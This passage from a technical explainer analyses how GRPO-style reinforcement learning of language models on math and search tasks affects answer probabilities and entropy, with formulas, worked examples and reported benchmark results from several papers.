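The smallest gains occurred mostly on questions where some wrong answers were nearly right. One question asked how many odd primes are less than 30. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly, then listed the odd numbers only up to 27, so it missed 29 and counted eight instead of nine. In another case, the answer was correct but in the wrong format. The DeepSeek model reached the correct answer to one problem several times, but kept checking its work until it reached the length limit.

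The prediction errors suggest why such answers matter. Suppose a correct and a wrong answer share a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9, with the remaining 0.1 on one alternative. The errors have a similarity of 0.02, so penalising the token in the wrong answer slightly lowers the correct answer's probability. Where the answers split, suppose the model gave each of two options a probability of 0.5. The similarity there is −0.5, so penalising the wrong option raises the correct answer's probability. If all the embeddings are equally similar and only matching positions count, 25 shared tokens with a probability of 0.9 cancel the gain from the token where the answers split. Shared tokens with a probability of 0.99 have far less effect, contributing only 0.0002 each.

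However, GRPO also rewards the shared steps when they appear in correct answers. In a group of eight with two correct answers, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. Assume that a step appears in exactly the same context in several answers:

| Correct answers with the step | Wrong answers with the step | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| 2 of 2 | 3 of 6 | +1.73 |
| 1 of 2 | 4 of 6 | −0.58 |

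A valid step gets a net penalty only if it is more common among wrong answers than among correct ones. Wrong answers that share most of their steps with correct ones can therefore slow learning without reversing it. A correct solution is at greater risk of a net penalty if its particular steps appear mainly in failed attempts.

The comparison with positive-only training may overstate the harm from penalties. Adam's first step changes every parameter by about the same amount, regardless of gradient size. If the test used Adam and trained on correct answers alone, the whole step would go toward making those answers more likely. Adding wrong answers would reverse some of these changes without making the step any longer. To first order, the correct answers could then only gain less probability, even if the penalties were useful. On a few questions, however, one Qwen model's correct answers gained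 more under full GRPO.

Making the sampled correct answers more likely also doesn't necessarily make the model more accurate. In a full training run on MATH with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, removing the negative advantages reduced average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%. The drop is small, and half of it comes from solving one fewer problem on the 30-problem AIME. But the result gives no reason to think that a larger rise in the probability of sampled correct answers leads to higher accuracy. Ren acknowledges this gap between a model's confidence and its ability. The one-step test also tracks only the correct answers used in the update, so it doesn't show what happened to correct answers that the model never sampled.

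### Removing only the harmful penalties

Deng and colleagues' remedy keeps most of the penalties and weakens those on selected tokens. For each token in a wrong answer, they multiply its embedding similarity and error similarity to each token in the group's correct answers, then sum the products. They call this sum the negative token hidden reward (NTHR). A high NTHR means that penalising the token would make the correct answers less likely.

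To set the NTHR threshold, they calculate the average influence of each correct answer's tokens on the group's correct answers, and take the lowest of these averages. A token in a wrong answer whose NTHR exceeds the threshold keeps only a fraction of its penalty. In the full training runs, this fraction is 2 × |0.5 − s|, where s is the share of correct answers in the group. The selected tokens therefore receive no penalty when four of eight answers are correct, and half the usual penalty when two are.

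In the prime-number example, the tokens with high NTHR included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to valid steps. To test the theory on whole questions, Deng and colleagues compared a score based on the same formula with the measured changes in log-probability. The score's top ten included five of the ten DeepSeek questions with the smallest gains or largest falls. The top ten in a random ranking of the 57 questions would include fewer than two of them on average. For the Qwen mathematics model, the score's top ten included six of the ten, against about two by chance. The formula therefore accounts for a good part of the effect, even though it leaves out everything below the last layer.

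Removing the penalties on high-NTHR tokens made the correct answers gain more than they did under standard GRPO. Removing penalties on the same number of random tokens helped much less. The full training runs gave these average accuracies over the five benchmarks:

| Model and training set | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
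| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaleR | 19.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

The improvements are consistent but depend on few test problems. The 3B model's score on the AMC competition rose from 35.0% to 47.5%, while the total of its other four scores fell slightly. Each model gave only one answer per problem, so the scores don't measure pass@k.

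The choice of tokens seems to matter. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH, weakening the penalty on every token of the wrong answers gave an average accuracy of 40.0%, below GRPO's 41.1%. Choosing tokens by NTHR gave between 41.5% and 41.9%, depending on the threshold. The size of the reduction matters too. When the remaining fraction of the penalty was s instead of 2 × |0.5 − s|, accuracy was 40.6%.

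NTHR adds little training time, because GRPO already processes each answer to obtain its original token probabilities, and the same pass produces the embeddings. It added 22 seconds to a training step of about 500 seconds.

### Collapse in search agents

If each fall in probability makes the next one larger, displacement could eventually ruin a training run. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025; ICLR 2026), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, argue that this happens when GRPO trains models to use a search engine. The model writes a query, reads the passages that come back, and either searches again or answers the question. The paper follows the design of an earlier system, Search-R1. GRPO runs of this kind often start well and then fail suddenly.

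Deng, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and tracked the probability of the correct answers. In the run they describe in most detail, this probability stayed almost flat at first while the reward rose. Between steps 60 and 120 it declined slowly, although the reward kept rising and the gradients looked normal. After about step 120 the probability dropped sharply, the gradients grew rapidly and the reward fell.

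They also repeated the one-update test at different stages of training, using the 3B Instruct model and the first 50 training questions, again excluding questions whose answers were all correct or all wrong. At steps 120 to 140, a single GRPO update made the correct answers less likely on more than half of the remaining questions.

Two features of search tasks could make displacement worse. First, wrong answers often begin with a good query, which GRPO penalised along with the rest of the answer. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers started with a search that returned the same documents as a search in a correct answer. The probability of the first query fell faster than that of the next action. Second, the retrieved passages are unlike text the model would write, and the model assigns lower probabilities to whatever it writes after them. More rounds of searching lowered these probabilities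 further.

Penalizing an unlikely wrong answer can start a loop. The gradient is larger for an unlikely token than for a likely one, so the penalty changes the shared weights more. If correct answers have embeddings similar to the wrong answer's, they become less likely too. The model then samples more low-probability tokens, and the next penalties change the weights even more. Deng, Li and colleagues call this a "death spiral". In their experiments, entropy rose sharply before the collapse, while response length and the share of valid searches hardly changed. The model eventually wrote random, meaningless tokens.

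The shared queries alone would probably not produce this loop. If a good query appears with the same wording and context in every correct answer and in 60% of the wrong ones, its total advantage in a group is still positive. The fall therefore requires another cause, such as differences in wording or the larger gradients of unlikely tokens.

The proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty to the loss when tokens in an answer with a positive or zero advantage become less likely than they were when sampled. The penalty is applied to each action separately, and only if the action as a whole has become less likely. All four models collapsed within 300 steps with standard GRPO, but none did with LLDS. A much weaker version of the penalty only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220.

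The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers across seven question-answering benchmarks. The PPO and GRPO scores come from the original Search-R1 work, and the GRPO scores are from the best checkpoint before collapse.

| Model | PPO | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Base | 30.3 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B Instruct | 32.5 | 33.6 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 43.1 | 35.0 | 48.0 |
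| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 38.5 | 39.6 | 48.3 |

A variant that protects the final answer less strongly, to encourage more searching, raised the 3B Base model's score to 44.0%. The paper reports this as a relative improvement of 45.2% over GRPO, but the scores in its table give 41%. For the 7B Base model, the improvement is much smaller when measured against PPO, which was already more stable than GRPO.

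These results show that preventing falls in probability can stabilise training, but they are weaker evidence that displacement from wrong answers caused the collapse. LLDS also protects answers with zero advantage, including those in groups where every attempt failed, so it is a general restraint on moving away from the model that generated the answers. Such a restraint could help even if the collapse had a different cause.

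Other researchers have blamed the mismatch, mentioned earlier, between the token probabilities computed by the generating and training software. Deng, Li and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why PPO remains comparatively stable. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to a steep fall in importance ratios, which can remove the gradient. A low ratio shrinks the gradient of a token with a positive advantage, while clipping removes the gradient of a token with a negative one. In both accounts, sampled tokens first become less likely, but the gradients then explode in one and vanish in the other. The two may describe different stages of the same failure.

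## Which updates raise entropy and which lower it

Rewarding a token that was already likely lowers the entropy at that position, and rewarding an unlikely token raises it. Penalties have the opposite effects. Over many samples, entropy falls if likelier tokens more often lead to correct answers, which tends to happen when a model is already fairly good at a task.

### The covariance formula

Cui and colleagues express this as a covariance, with a proof adapted from a 2025 post by Jiacai Liu. Consider one position, where token i has probability p_i and an update changes its logit by a small amount Δz_i. Entropy is −Σ p_i log p_i, so a small change in the probabilities changes it by

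ΔH ≈ −Σ_i (log p_i + 1) · Δp_i = −Σ_i log p_i · Δp_i

The 1 drops out because the changes in probability add up to zero. As shown earlier, softmax changes each probability by p_i times the gap between its own logit's change and the average change, m = Σ_j p_j Δz_j. Substituting this gives

ΔH ≈ −Σ_i p_i · log p_i · (Δz_i − m) = −Cov(log p, Δz)

The covariance weights each token by its probability. It is positive when the logits of likely tokens rise relative to those of unlikely ones, which makes the distribution more peaked and lowers its entropy. If an update adds the same amount to every logit, the covariance is zero and entropy doesn't change.

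Cui and colleagues assume a separate logit parameter for every combination of preceding text and next token. The formula above holds for any small logit changes, even without this assumption. They need the assumption in the next step, to calculate how large the changes are.

Let A_i now stand for the average advantage of answers that continue with token i from this position, and let η be the learning rate. Averaged over samples, the update derived earlier, Δz = η · A_k · (e_k − p), changes logit i by η · p_i · A_i, provided that the advantages at this position average zero. (If they don't, their average must first be subtracted from A_i.) For the ordinary policy gradient, the expected entropy change is therefore

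ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log p, p · A)

The natural policy gradient removes the factor of p_i, so the logit changes by η · A_i and

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log p, A)

The table applies both formulas to the earlier five-token example, with three made-up sets of success rates. Each advantage is the token's success rate minus the average success rate at the position, and the entropy changes are per unit of learning rate.

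| Success rate after the 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01 tokens | Entropy change, policy gradient | Entropy change, natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 40%, 40%, 40%, 40% | −0.030 | −0.099 |
| 40%, 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | +0.030 | +0.099 |
| 55%, 20%, 95%, 50%, 50% | −0.010 | +0.015 |

Entropy falls in the first case, where the likeliest token is the best choice, and rises in the second, where it is the worst. In the third case the two formulas give different results. The 0.10 token is by far the best choice, but the ordinary gradient multiplies its push by 0.10. Cui and colleagues checked the ordinary formula against a training run but based their entropy-control methods on the natural one.

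The derivation does not require the covariance to be positive. Cui and colleagues suggest that it is positive early in training because the model's confidence is well calibrated, so likely answers tend to be right. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that correct answers tend to come from safer choices, while more exploratory answers fail more often.

### The effect of one sampled token

GRPO can't compute these covariances at a single position, because it has no advantage for tokens the model didn't sample. Wang and colleagues derive a version that needs only the sampled token and the model's probabilities. It uses an entropy score for each token:

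u_i = p_i · (H + log p_i)

The average of log p_i is −H, so the covariance formula is the same as ΔH ≈ −Σ_i u_i · Δz_i. In other words, raising token i's logit by a small amount lowers entropy by u_i times that amount. Putting in the logit changes from one sampled token k, Δz = a(e_k − p), gives

ΔH ≈ −a · (u_k − ū)

where ū = Σ_i p_i u_i is the average score. As before, a is the learning rate times the advantage, multiplied by the importance ratio with PPO or GRPO.

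In the five-token example, H is 1.058 and ū is 0.160. The table splits the effect of a penalty with a = −1 into the part from lowering the sampled token's logit and the part from raising every logit in proportion to its probability. Some sums differ by 0.001 because of rounding.

| Penalised token | Lower its own logit by 1 | Raise each logit by its token's probability | Total entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|
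| 0.60 | +0.328 | −0.160 | +0.168 |
| 0.25 | −0.082 | −0.160 | −0.242 |
| 0.10 | −0.124 | −0.160 | −0.285 |
| 0.04 | −0.086 | −0.160 | −0.247 |
| 0.01 | −0.035 | −0.160 | −0.196 |

Rewarding each token has exactly the opposite effect, so rewarding the 0.60 token lowers entropy by 0.168 and rewarding the 0.01 token raises it by 0.196.

The second part is the same for every penalised token and measures how much the squeezing effect changes entropy. When the penalised token has almost no probability, the first part is close to zero, but the second still lowers entropy by about 0.160. Entropy falls most when the penalty hits the token with probability 0.10, which is unlikely but not the rarest.

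To recover the covariance formula, average −η · A_k · (u_k − ū) over the tokens the model might sample. If the advantages average zero, the term with ū disappears, leaving

−η · Σ_k p_k · A_k · u_k = −η · Σ_k p_k · (log p_k + H) · (p_k · A_k)

The right-hand side is −η · Cov(log p, p · A), as before. If every token receives the same advantage, the average change in entropy is zero. For example, under a uniform penalty, the token with probability 0.60 contributes 0.60 × 0.168 = +0.101 to the average, and the other four contribute −0.061, −0.028, −0.010 and −0.002.

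### Four kinds of update

The sign of an update's effect on entropy depends on two things, the sign of the advantage and whether the sampled token was likely or unlikely:

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | Entropy falls (−0.168 for the 0.60 token) | Entropy rises (+0.196 for the 0.01 token) |
| Penalised | Entropy rises (+0.168 for the 0.60 token) | Entropy falls (−0.196 for the 0.01 token) |

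Several groups have arrived at the four cases in this table. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, call them, clockwise from the top left, exploitation, exploration, suppression and error correction. *STARE* (2026) describes them in terms of surprisal, the negative log-probability of a token. Tang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and others isolated or strengthened particular cases in training runs and found that entropy moved in the predicted directions.

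The papers differ on where "likely" begins. The exact boundary is the probability at which a token's entropy score equals ū. In the five-token example, this is about 0.48, or a surprisal of 0.73. Hao and colleagues' formula instead changes sign at exp(−H), which is 0.35 in the same example. This second boundary is exact when an update changes only the sampled token's logit, as in the first column of numbers in the penalty table.

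In *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) call a token a "peak" if its probability is at least S, the sum of squared probabilities (0.43 here), and a "valley" if it is lower. They show that rewarding a valley token raises entropy and penalising one lowers it. Peak tokens usually have the opposite effect, with exceptions near S.

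Both shortcuts can be wrong about whether an update raises or lowers entropy. With probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, exp(−H) is 0.39, so Hao and colleagues' boundary puts the 0.40 token on the likely side, but rewarding it raises entropy by 0.042. The peak and valley test correctly classifies this token as a valley, because S is 0.42. With probabilities of 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07, S is 0.438, so the test counts the 0.45 token as a peak, but rewarding it raises entropy by 0.0045. Errors like these affect tokens with intermediate probabilities, not the clear cases in the four-case table.

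### Why penalties seem both to preserve and to destroy entropy

Zhu and colleagues, and later Hao and colleagues, found that entropy stayed high when they trained only on wrong answers and collapsed quickly when they trained only on correct ones. Other work, including Ren and Sutherland's, finds instead that penalties make distributions more peaked. Both findings are consistent with the four-case table, because a penalty raises entropy when it falls on a confident mistake and lowers it when it falls on an unlikely token.

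YSS and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B on mathematics problems using one kind of update at a time. Penalising only likely tokens raised entropy until the model wrote increasingly random text. Penalising only unlikely tokens often improved the reward at first, but the model later became confident and repetitive. Training on wrong answers normally combines both kinds of update, so its effect on entropy depends on the balance between them.

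A common explanation for the high entropy under negative-only training is that models sample likely tokens most often. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) argues that most rewards therefore go to likely tokens and concentrate the distribution, while most penalties shift probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones.

This argument is incomplete because the size of each update matters as well as the number of updates. In the five-token example, the model samples the 0.60 token more often than all the others combined, but each of those samples changes entropy less. These differences cancel, so a uniform penalty has no effect on average. The argument also leaves out squeezing, which can make some unsampled tokens less likely.

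What matters is whether the likely tokens receive more than their share of the penalties. Suppose again that 70% of answers are correct after the 0.60 token and 40% after any other. Correct answers get a weight of +1 and wrong ones −1. The average contributions to the entropy change are:

| | From the 0.60 token | From the other four tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for correct answers | −0.071 | +0.040 | −0.030 |
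| Penalties for wrong answers | +0.030 | −0.061 | −0.030 |

The 0.60 token appears in 60% of all samples but only 43% of wrong answers, so the penalties that raise entropy are too few to offset those that lower it. If the success rates were reversed, the token would appear in 75% of wrong answers, and both rewards and penalties would raise entropy by 0.030.

The two totals match because positive-only and negative-only training have the same expected update. The large difference in entropy in actual runs must therefore come from the complications described earlier, such as sampling noise and clipping. The four-case table shows the effect of each sampled token, but that isn't enough to explain why entropy collapses only in positive-only training.

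### Entropy polarity

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, derive the same sampled-token formula as Wang and colleagues and use it to label each update. They define a token's intrinsic entropy tendency as ū − u_k, the entropy change per unit of step size when the token is rewarded. Multiplying this by the advantage gives the update's entropy polarity:

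polarity = A · (ū − u_k)

Polarity is positive when an update raises entropy and negative when the update lowers it. In the five-token example, a penalty of −1 on the token with probability 0.60 has a polarity of +0.168, so it raises entropy.

Zhang and colleagues' main theoretical addition is an asymmetry between raising and lowering entropy. The average score ū equals the covariance between a token's probability and its log-probability, which can't be negative because the two always rise together. When the model is rewarded for an unlikely token, one with probability below exp(−H), both parts of the tendency, −u_k and ū, raise entropy. For a likelier token, −u_k lowers entropy while ū raises it, so entropy falls only if u_k is larger than ū. But the model samples likely tokens much more often, so they conclude that entropy collapse is easier to trigger than to reverse.

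The asymmetry is clearer when the model is nearly certain of the next token. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each. Rewarding the likely token lowers entropy by only 0.005, while rewarding one of the others raises it by 0.172, about 32 times as much. But the model samples one of the three unlikely tokens only 3% of the time. In a group of eight answers that reach this position, there is a 78% chance that none contains an unlikely token there, in which case rewards at this position can only lower entropy.

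However, the asymmetry is in how often the two kinds of update occur, not in their average effect. If every sample at this position received the same reward, the frequent small decreases and the rare large increases would average to exactly zero. This follows from an identity in Zhang and colleagues' appendix, which shows that the token-specific part and the shared part have the same average size for a fixed advantage. The asymmetry can therefore explain a steady fall in entropy only if probability and advantage are linked or if chance plays a role, as in a run where the rare tokens never come up.

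To test the formula, Zhang and colleagues plotted polarity against the measured change in entropy between consecutive training steps and found that the two aligned closely. They also found that a small share of updates with very large polarity accounted for much of the total effect. Connecting words such as "and", "that" and "first" were common among the tokens with the largest positive polarity. Tokens with large negative polarity were more often formulaic or close to an answer, such as "find", "product" and "final". The tokens with large positive polarity also tended to appear at higher-entropy positions, where more continuations were plausible.

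Hao and colleagues tested their own, related formula during GRPO training of three Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The correlation between predicted and measured entropy changes was 0.39 to 0.42, and the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values, was 0.61 to 0.72. The formula predicts the order of entropy changes fairly well but leaves much of the variation in their size unexplained.

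For Cui and colleagues' covariance estimate, the ordinary correlation was at most 0.05 and the rank correlation at most 0.08. This poor fit doesn't contradict the covariance theorem, which compares each token with the others at the same position. The estimate instead subtracts the average log-probability of all the tokens in a batch, so it mixes positions where one token has nearly all the probability with positions where several tokens are likely. Hao and colleagues likewise blame the low correlations on an assumption that entropy is uniform across the batch.

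### When positions share weights

All these formulas describe an update's effect at the position where the model sampled the token, as if each position had its own logits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real models share parameters across positions, but argue that the combined single-token effects dominate when the learning rate is small and that interactions between tokens are higher-order.

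The formula for shared weights in the previous section shows why this defence is too strong. When an update changes the unembedding matrix, its effects on the sampled position and on other positions are both proportional to the learning rate, so a smaller learning rate shrinks them by the same factor.

The effect can even have the opposite sign. Suppose a second position has the same five probabilities, but with those of the two most likely tokens swapped, and that the product of the two embeddings is 1. Penalising the token with a probability of 0.60 at the first position raises entropy at that position by 0.168. The same update lowers entropy by 0.099 at the second position, where that token has a probability of 0.25. The single-position formula can still predict the overall trend if such effects are small or mostly cancel, and the measured correlations suggest that it captures a real part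 of the change.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, avoid the assumption of separate logits by starting from the actual changes in probability. They prove that a reward lowers entropy, and a penalty raises it, whenever the sampled token's probability is above

Π_{i≠k} p_i^{w_i}, with w_i = −Δp_i / Δp_k

The weight w_i is the share of token k's gain that token i supplies, or the share of token k's loss that token i receives. When all the weights are positive, the threshold is a weighted geometric mean of the other tokens' probabilities. If the update penalises the 0.60 token in the original example, 74% of the lost probability goes to the 0.25 token and 19% to the 0.10 token, and the threshold is 0.18. The sampled token's probability is well above that, so entropy rises. If the update penalises the 0.01 token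 instead, the most likely token gains more than seven times what the sampled token loses, and three of the weights are negative. The threshold is then far above 1, so the sampled token's probability must be below it, and entropy falls.

This result applies to any network because it takes the changes in probability as given. For the same reason, we can't use it to predict whether entropy will rise or fall until we know those changes, whereas Wang and colleagues' formula requires only the probabilities before the update.

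Li and colleagues extend the condition to whole answers, comparing an answer's log-likelihood with a similar threshold summed over its tokens. In their runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, the average log-likelihood was above the threshold under positive-only training, negative-only training and GRPO. They conclude that rewarding an answer tends to lower entropy and penalising one tends to raise it. These are averages, so penalising a particular answer could still lower entropy.

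The model also consistently assigned higher likelihood to correct answers than to wrong ones, which is the link between probability and advantage that the covariance formula requires. Li and colleagues use this difference to explain why entropy falls under GRPO even though its advantages average zero. In their account, rewarding confident correct answers lowers entropy more than penalising less confident wrong ones raises it.

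## Entropy collapse as measured in training runs

If more likely tokens lead to correct answers more often, ordinary training should lower entropy. Entropy does usually fall in runs with nothing to prevent it, mostly early in training. Cui and colleagues found that accuracy levels off over the same period. The entropy drop and the plateau clearly occur together in their runs, but later experiments give little reason to think that low entropy alone causes the plateau.

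### Eleven models without entropy control

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models on mathematics and programming problems. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families and had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. They used the standard clipping range of 0.2 but no entropy bonus or KL penalty, and they dropped prompts whose sampled answers were all correct or all wrong.

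In every run, entropy fell sharply at the start and then kept declining towards zero. Accuracy on validation problems rose quickly and then levelled off. Averaged over the 11 models, each trained for 2,400 gradient steps, the timing was almost the same for both:

| Part of training | Share of the total entropy loss | Share of the total accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 steps | 73% | 76% |
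| First 800 steps | 94% | 93% |

The last two thirds of training therefore brought only about 7% of the improvement.

### The fitted law

Cui and colleagues plotted accuracy against entropy and fitted the curve

R = −a · exp(H) + b

where R is validation accuracy, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and training set. As an example with made-up constants, let a = 0.3 and b = 0.8. Accuracy is then 30.5% at an entropy of 0.5, 43.4% at 0.2 and 50% at zero. Entropy can't go below zero, so the curve implies a ceiling of b − a, which is 50% here.

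These two constants, a and b, were enough to fit more than 200 measurements from a run. GRPO and two other algorithms gave about the same curve when used to train Qwen2.5-7B, but different training data gave a different curve. Within the Qwen2.5 family, a and b changed steadily with the logarithm of model size. Cui and colleagues suggest using this pattern to predict a large model's performance from runs on smaller ones.

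They also tested forecasts within a run by fitting the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and using it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points for mathematics and 1.2 for programming. At the final step, the errors were 0.5 and 1.9 points, respectively.

This forecast is less impressive than it sounds, because the models had on average made three quarters of their total gain after 8% of training. The first 36 steps were 15% of training, so the forecast covered the flat part of the curve. It also converts entropy into accuracy, so it requires either the later entropy values or an assumption that entropy will reach zero.

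The exponential shape is also hard to confirm. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at an entropy of 0.37, and between that value and zero the fitted curve deviates from a straight line by less than 5% of its total rise.

Cui and colleagues limit the law to runs without entropy control, and they note that other researchers saw different entropy patterns with different starting models or off-policy data. They attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy, not to reinforcement learning itself.

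### Does covariance predict the fall?

The covariance formula is hard to test directly, because it requires the advantages of tokens that the model never sampled.

Cui and colleagues avoided this problem by treating each complete answer as a single action. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with on-policy GRPO and calculated the covariance across the answers to each prompt, using each answer's log-probability averaged over its length. The covariance and the drop in entropy per step were both large at first, then settled at lower levels. The covariance stayed positive, which fits the continuing decline in entropy.

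Cui and colleagues call this an exact match in their abstract, but they report no correlation coefficient, and the plotted curves are only similar in shape. Many quantities start high and shrink as training slows, so a shared trend is weak evidence for the formula.

They also sorted the prompts into three groups by difficulty and found that the covariance was highest on the easiest. This makes sense because a model's likeliest answers to easy problems are usually right, while its confidence on hard problems is a poor predictor of correctness. The result implies that easy prompts reduce entropy more per update, but they plotted only the covariance for each group, so they didn't show this directly.

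Wang and colleagues ran a stronger test, in which they intervened in the updates. They used the sign of each token's entropy score, which is positive for tokens with a probability above exp(−H) and negative for the rest. In separate runs, they kept only the updates on one kind of token:

| Answers used | Updates only on likelier tokens | Updates only on less likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Entropy fell | Entropy rose |
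| Wrong | Entropy rose | Entropy fell |

All four results match the predictions. Further runs did the reverse and removed one kind of update. For correct answers, entropy rose out of control without the updates on more likely tokens and fell continuously without those on less likely tokens.

These experiments show that ordinary training combines strong opposing effects, and that entropy falls when one slightly outweighs the other. They test only the direction of the change in entropy, not whether the formula can predict how much entropy a particular training step will remove.

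*Revisiting Entropy* tested that and found almost no relationship. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in five ways and recorded two versions of the covariance at each step, one for the ordinary policy gradient and one for the natural policy gradient. They calculated each one's rank correlation with the entropy lost in that step. If the theory predicted individual steps well, these correlations would be strongly positive.

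| Training run | Ordinary version | Natural version |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Only tokens with zero or negative advantage | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| Only tokens with zero or positive advantage | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| Positive advantages reweighted to hold entropy steady | +0.02 | +0.03 |

With about 400 steps per run, chance alone would often produce correlations of 0.05 in either direction. Only the correlation of −0.20 is clearly distinguishable from chance, and its sign is the opposite of the predicted one.

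The researchers suspect the optimiser is the cause, because the theory assumes plain gradient descent and they trained with AdamW, a version of Adam. With AdamW's usual settings, the current batch contributes only a tenth of the averaged gradient used in each step, so the covariance in one batch describes only a small part of the next step.

However, the optimiser is probably not the main reason the covariance estimate failed. Hao and colleagues' single-token formula also assumes plain gradient steps, so an optimiser mismatch should have made it inaccurate too, yet it predicted the order of entropy changes fairly well in the same runs.

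A likelier reason is the problem noted earlier, that a covariance recorded during training has to combine tokens from different positions.

Noise makes the test even harder. In the run with one update per batch, entropy fell from 0.37 to 0.12, an average of about 0.0006 per step, but some single steps changed it by 0.02 or more. If each step's entropy is measured on a new batch of prompts, much of this step-to-step change comes from differences between the prompts. A covariance could follow the slow trend, as in Cui and colleagues' plot, without predicting how entropy changes at the next step.

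*Revisiting Entropy* also helps explain why the fall in entropy slows down. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave correct answers clearly higher probabilities than wrong ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap. As the gap closes, probability becomes a weaker predictor of reward, so the covariance should shrink.

### Do rewarded tokens drive the collapse?

*Revisiting Entropy* concludes that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. The central evidence comes from runs that left out either the positive or the negative advantages. These are the entropies at the end of training:

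| Tokens used in training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens (GRPO) | 0.018 | 0.038 |
| Only zero or positive advantage | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| Only zero or negative advantage | 0.884 | 2.180 |

Entropy was already close to zero under GRPO, so leaving out the negative advantages hardly changed the result. Leaving out the positive ones prevented the collapse entirely. Another run excluded positive advantages for the first half of training, then gradually raised their weight from 0 to 1. Entropy rose at first and declined as the weight increased.

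In this set-up, entropy collapses only when training includes rewarded tokens. But "positive advantage" is too broad a description of the cause, because rewarding an unlikely token raises entropy in the four-case table, which Wang and colleagues confirmed in runs on correct answers.

Positive-only and negative-only training also have the same expected update under plain on-policy training, so the roughly sixtyfold difference in the Qwen runs must have another cause.

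One possible explanation is clipping, which can block large increases for unlikely tokens in correct answers and large decreases for unlikely tokens in wrong answers. The blocked increases would have raised entropy and the blocked decreases would have lowered it, so clipping pushes entropy down when training on correct answers and up when training on wrong ones, as observed. Clipping never acts with one update per batch, so this explanation could be tested by comparing such runs with the study's one-sided runs, which all used four.

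### Repeated updates and narrow training data

The number of updates per batch also affects how fast entropy falls. *Revisiting Entropy* compared one, two and four updates, averaging accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy on each problem is the average over 64 answers, which estimates pass@1.

| Model | Updates per batch | Final entropy | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
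| | 2 | 0.023 | 44.8 | 73.2 |
| | 4 | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1 | 0.136 | 26.0 | 53.7 |
| | 2 | 0.050 | 22.3 | 57.4 |
| | 4 | 0.038 | 21.4 | 57.4 |

Making more updates per batch lowered the final entropy of both models. The researchers attribute this to off-policy data, since every update after the first uses answers from a slightly older version of the model. But they got the extra updates by splitting each batch into smaller parts, so these runs also took more optimiser steps. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of older data from the effect of more steps.

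As entropy fell, Qwen's accuracy rose slightly and its pass@64 dropped, while Llama's accuracy dropped and its pass@64 rose.

Training on fewer problems also lowered entropy. *Revisiting Entropy* reports that, with one update per batch, final entropy was 0.118 for the full set of about 17,000 problems, 0.104 for a random 2,538 and 0.029 for a random 616. Subsets of the same sizes built from clusters of similar problems gave lower entropy than the random subsets at four of the five sizes, but the differences were small, and the number of problems mattered more. Each problem comes up more often in a smaller set, and this repetition could account for much of the effect.

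Accuracy hardly depended on the size of the training set. The model trained on 616 similar problems averaged 45.1% accuracy, compared with 44.1% for the model trained on the full set. Its pass@64 was lower, however, at 69.6% versus 74.4%.

### Could entropy recover later?

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that entropy collapse may be only the first of two stages. In their account, training first concentrates probability on good tokens that the model already samples often. If training continues long enough, probability can then move to better tokens that were originally rare.

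The argument is based on the formula for the average change in a token's logit. This change is proportional to the token's probability, so a rare token's logit barely changes on average, however good the token is.

Suppose a position has three options. The first has probability 0.50 and leads to a correct answer 80% of the time. The second has probability 0.01 and always leads to a correct answer, and the third has probability 0.49 and never does. Per unit of learning rate, the first option gains 0.098 in probability and the third loses about as much, while the second gains less than 0.0001.

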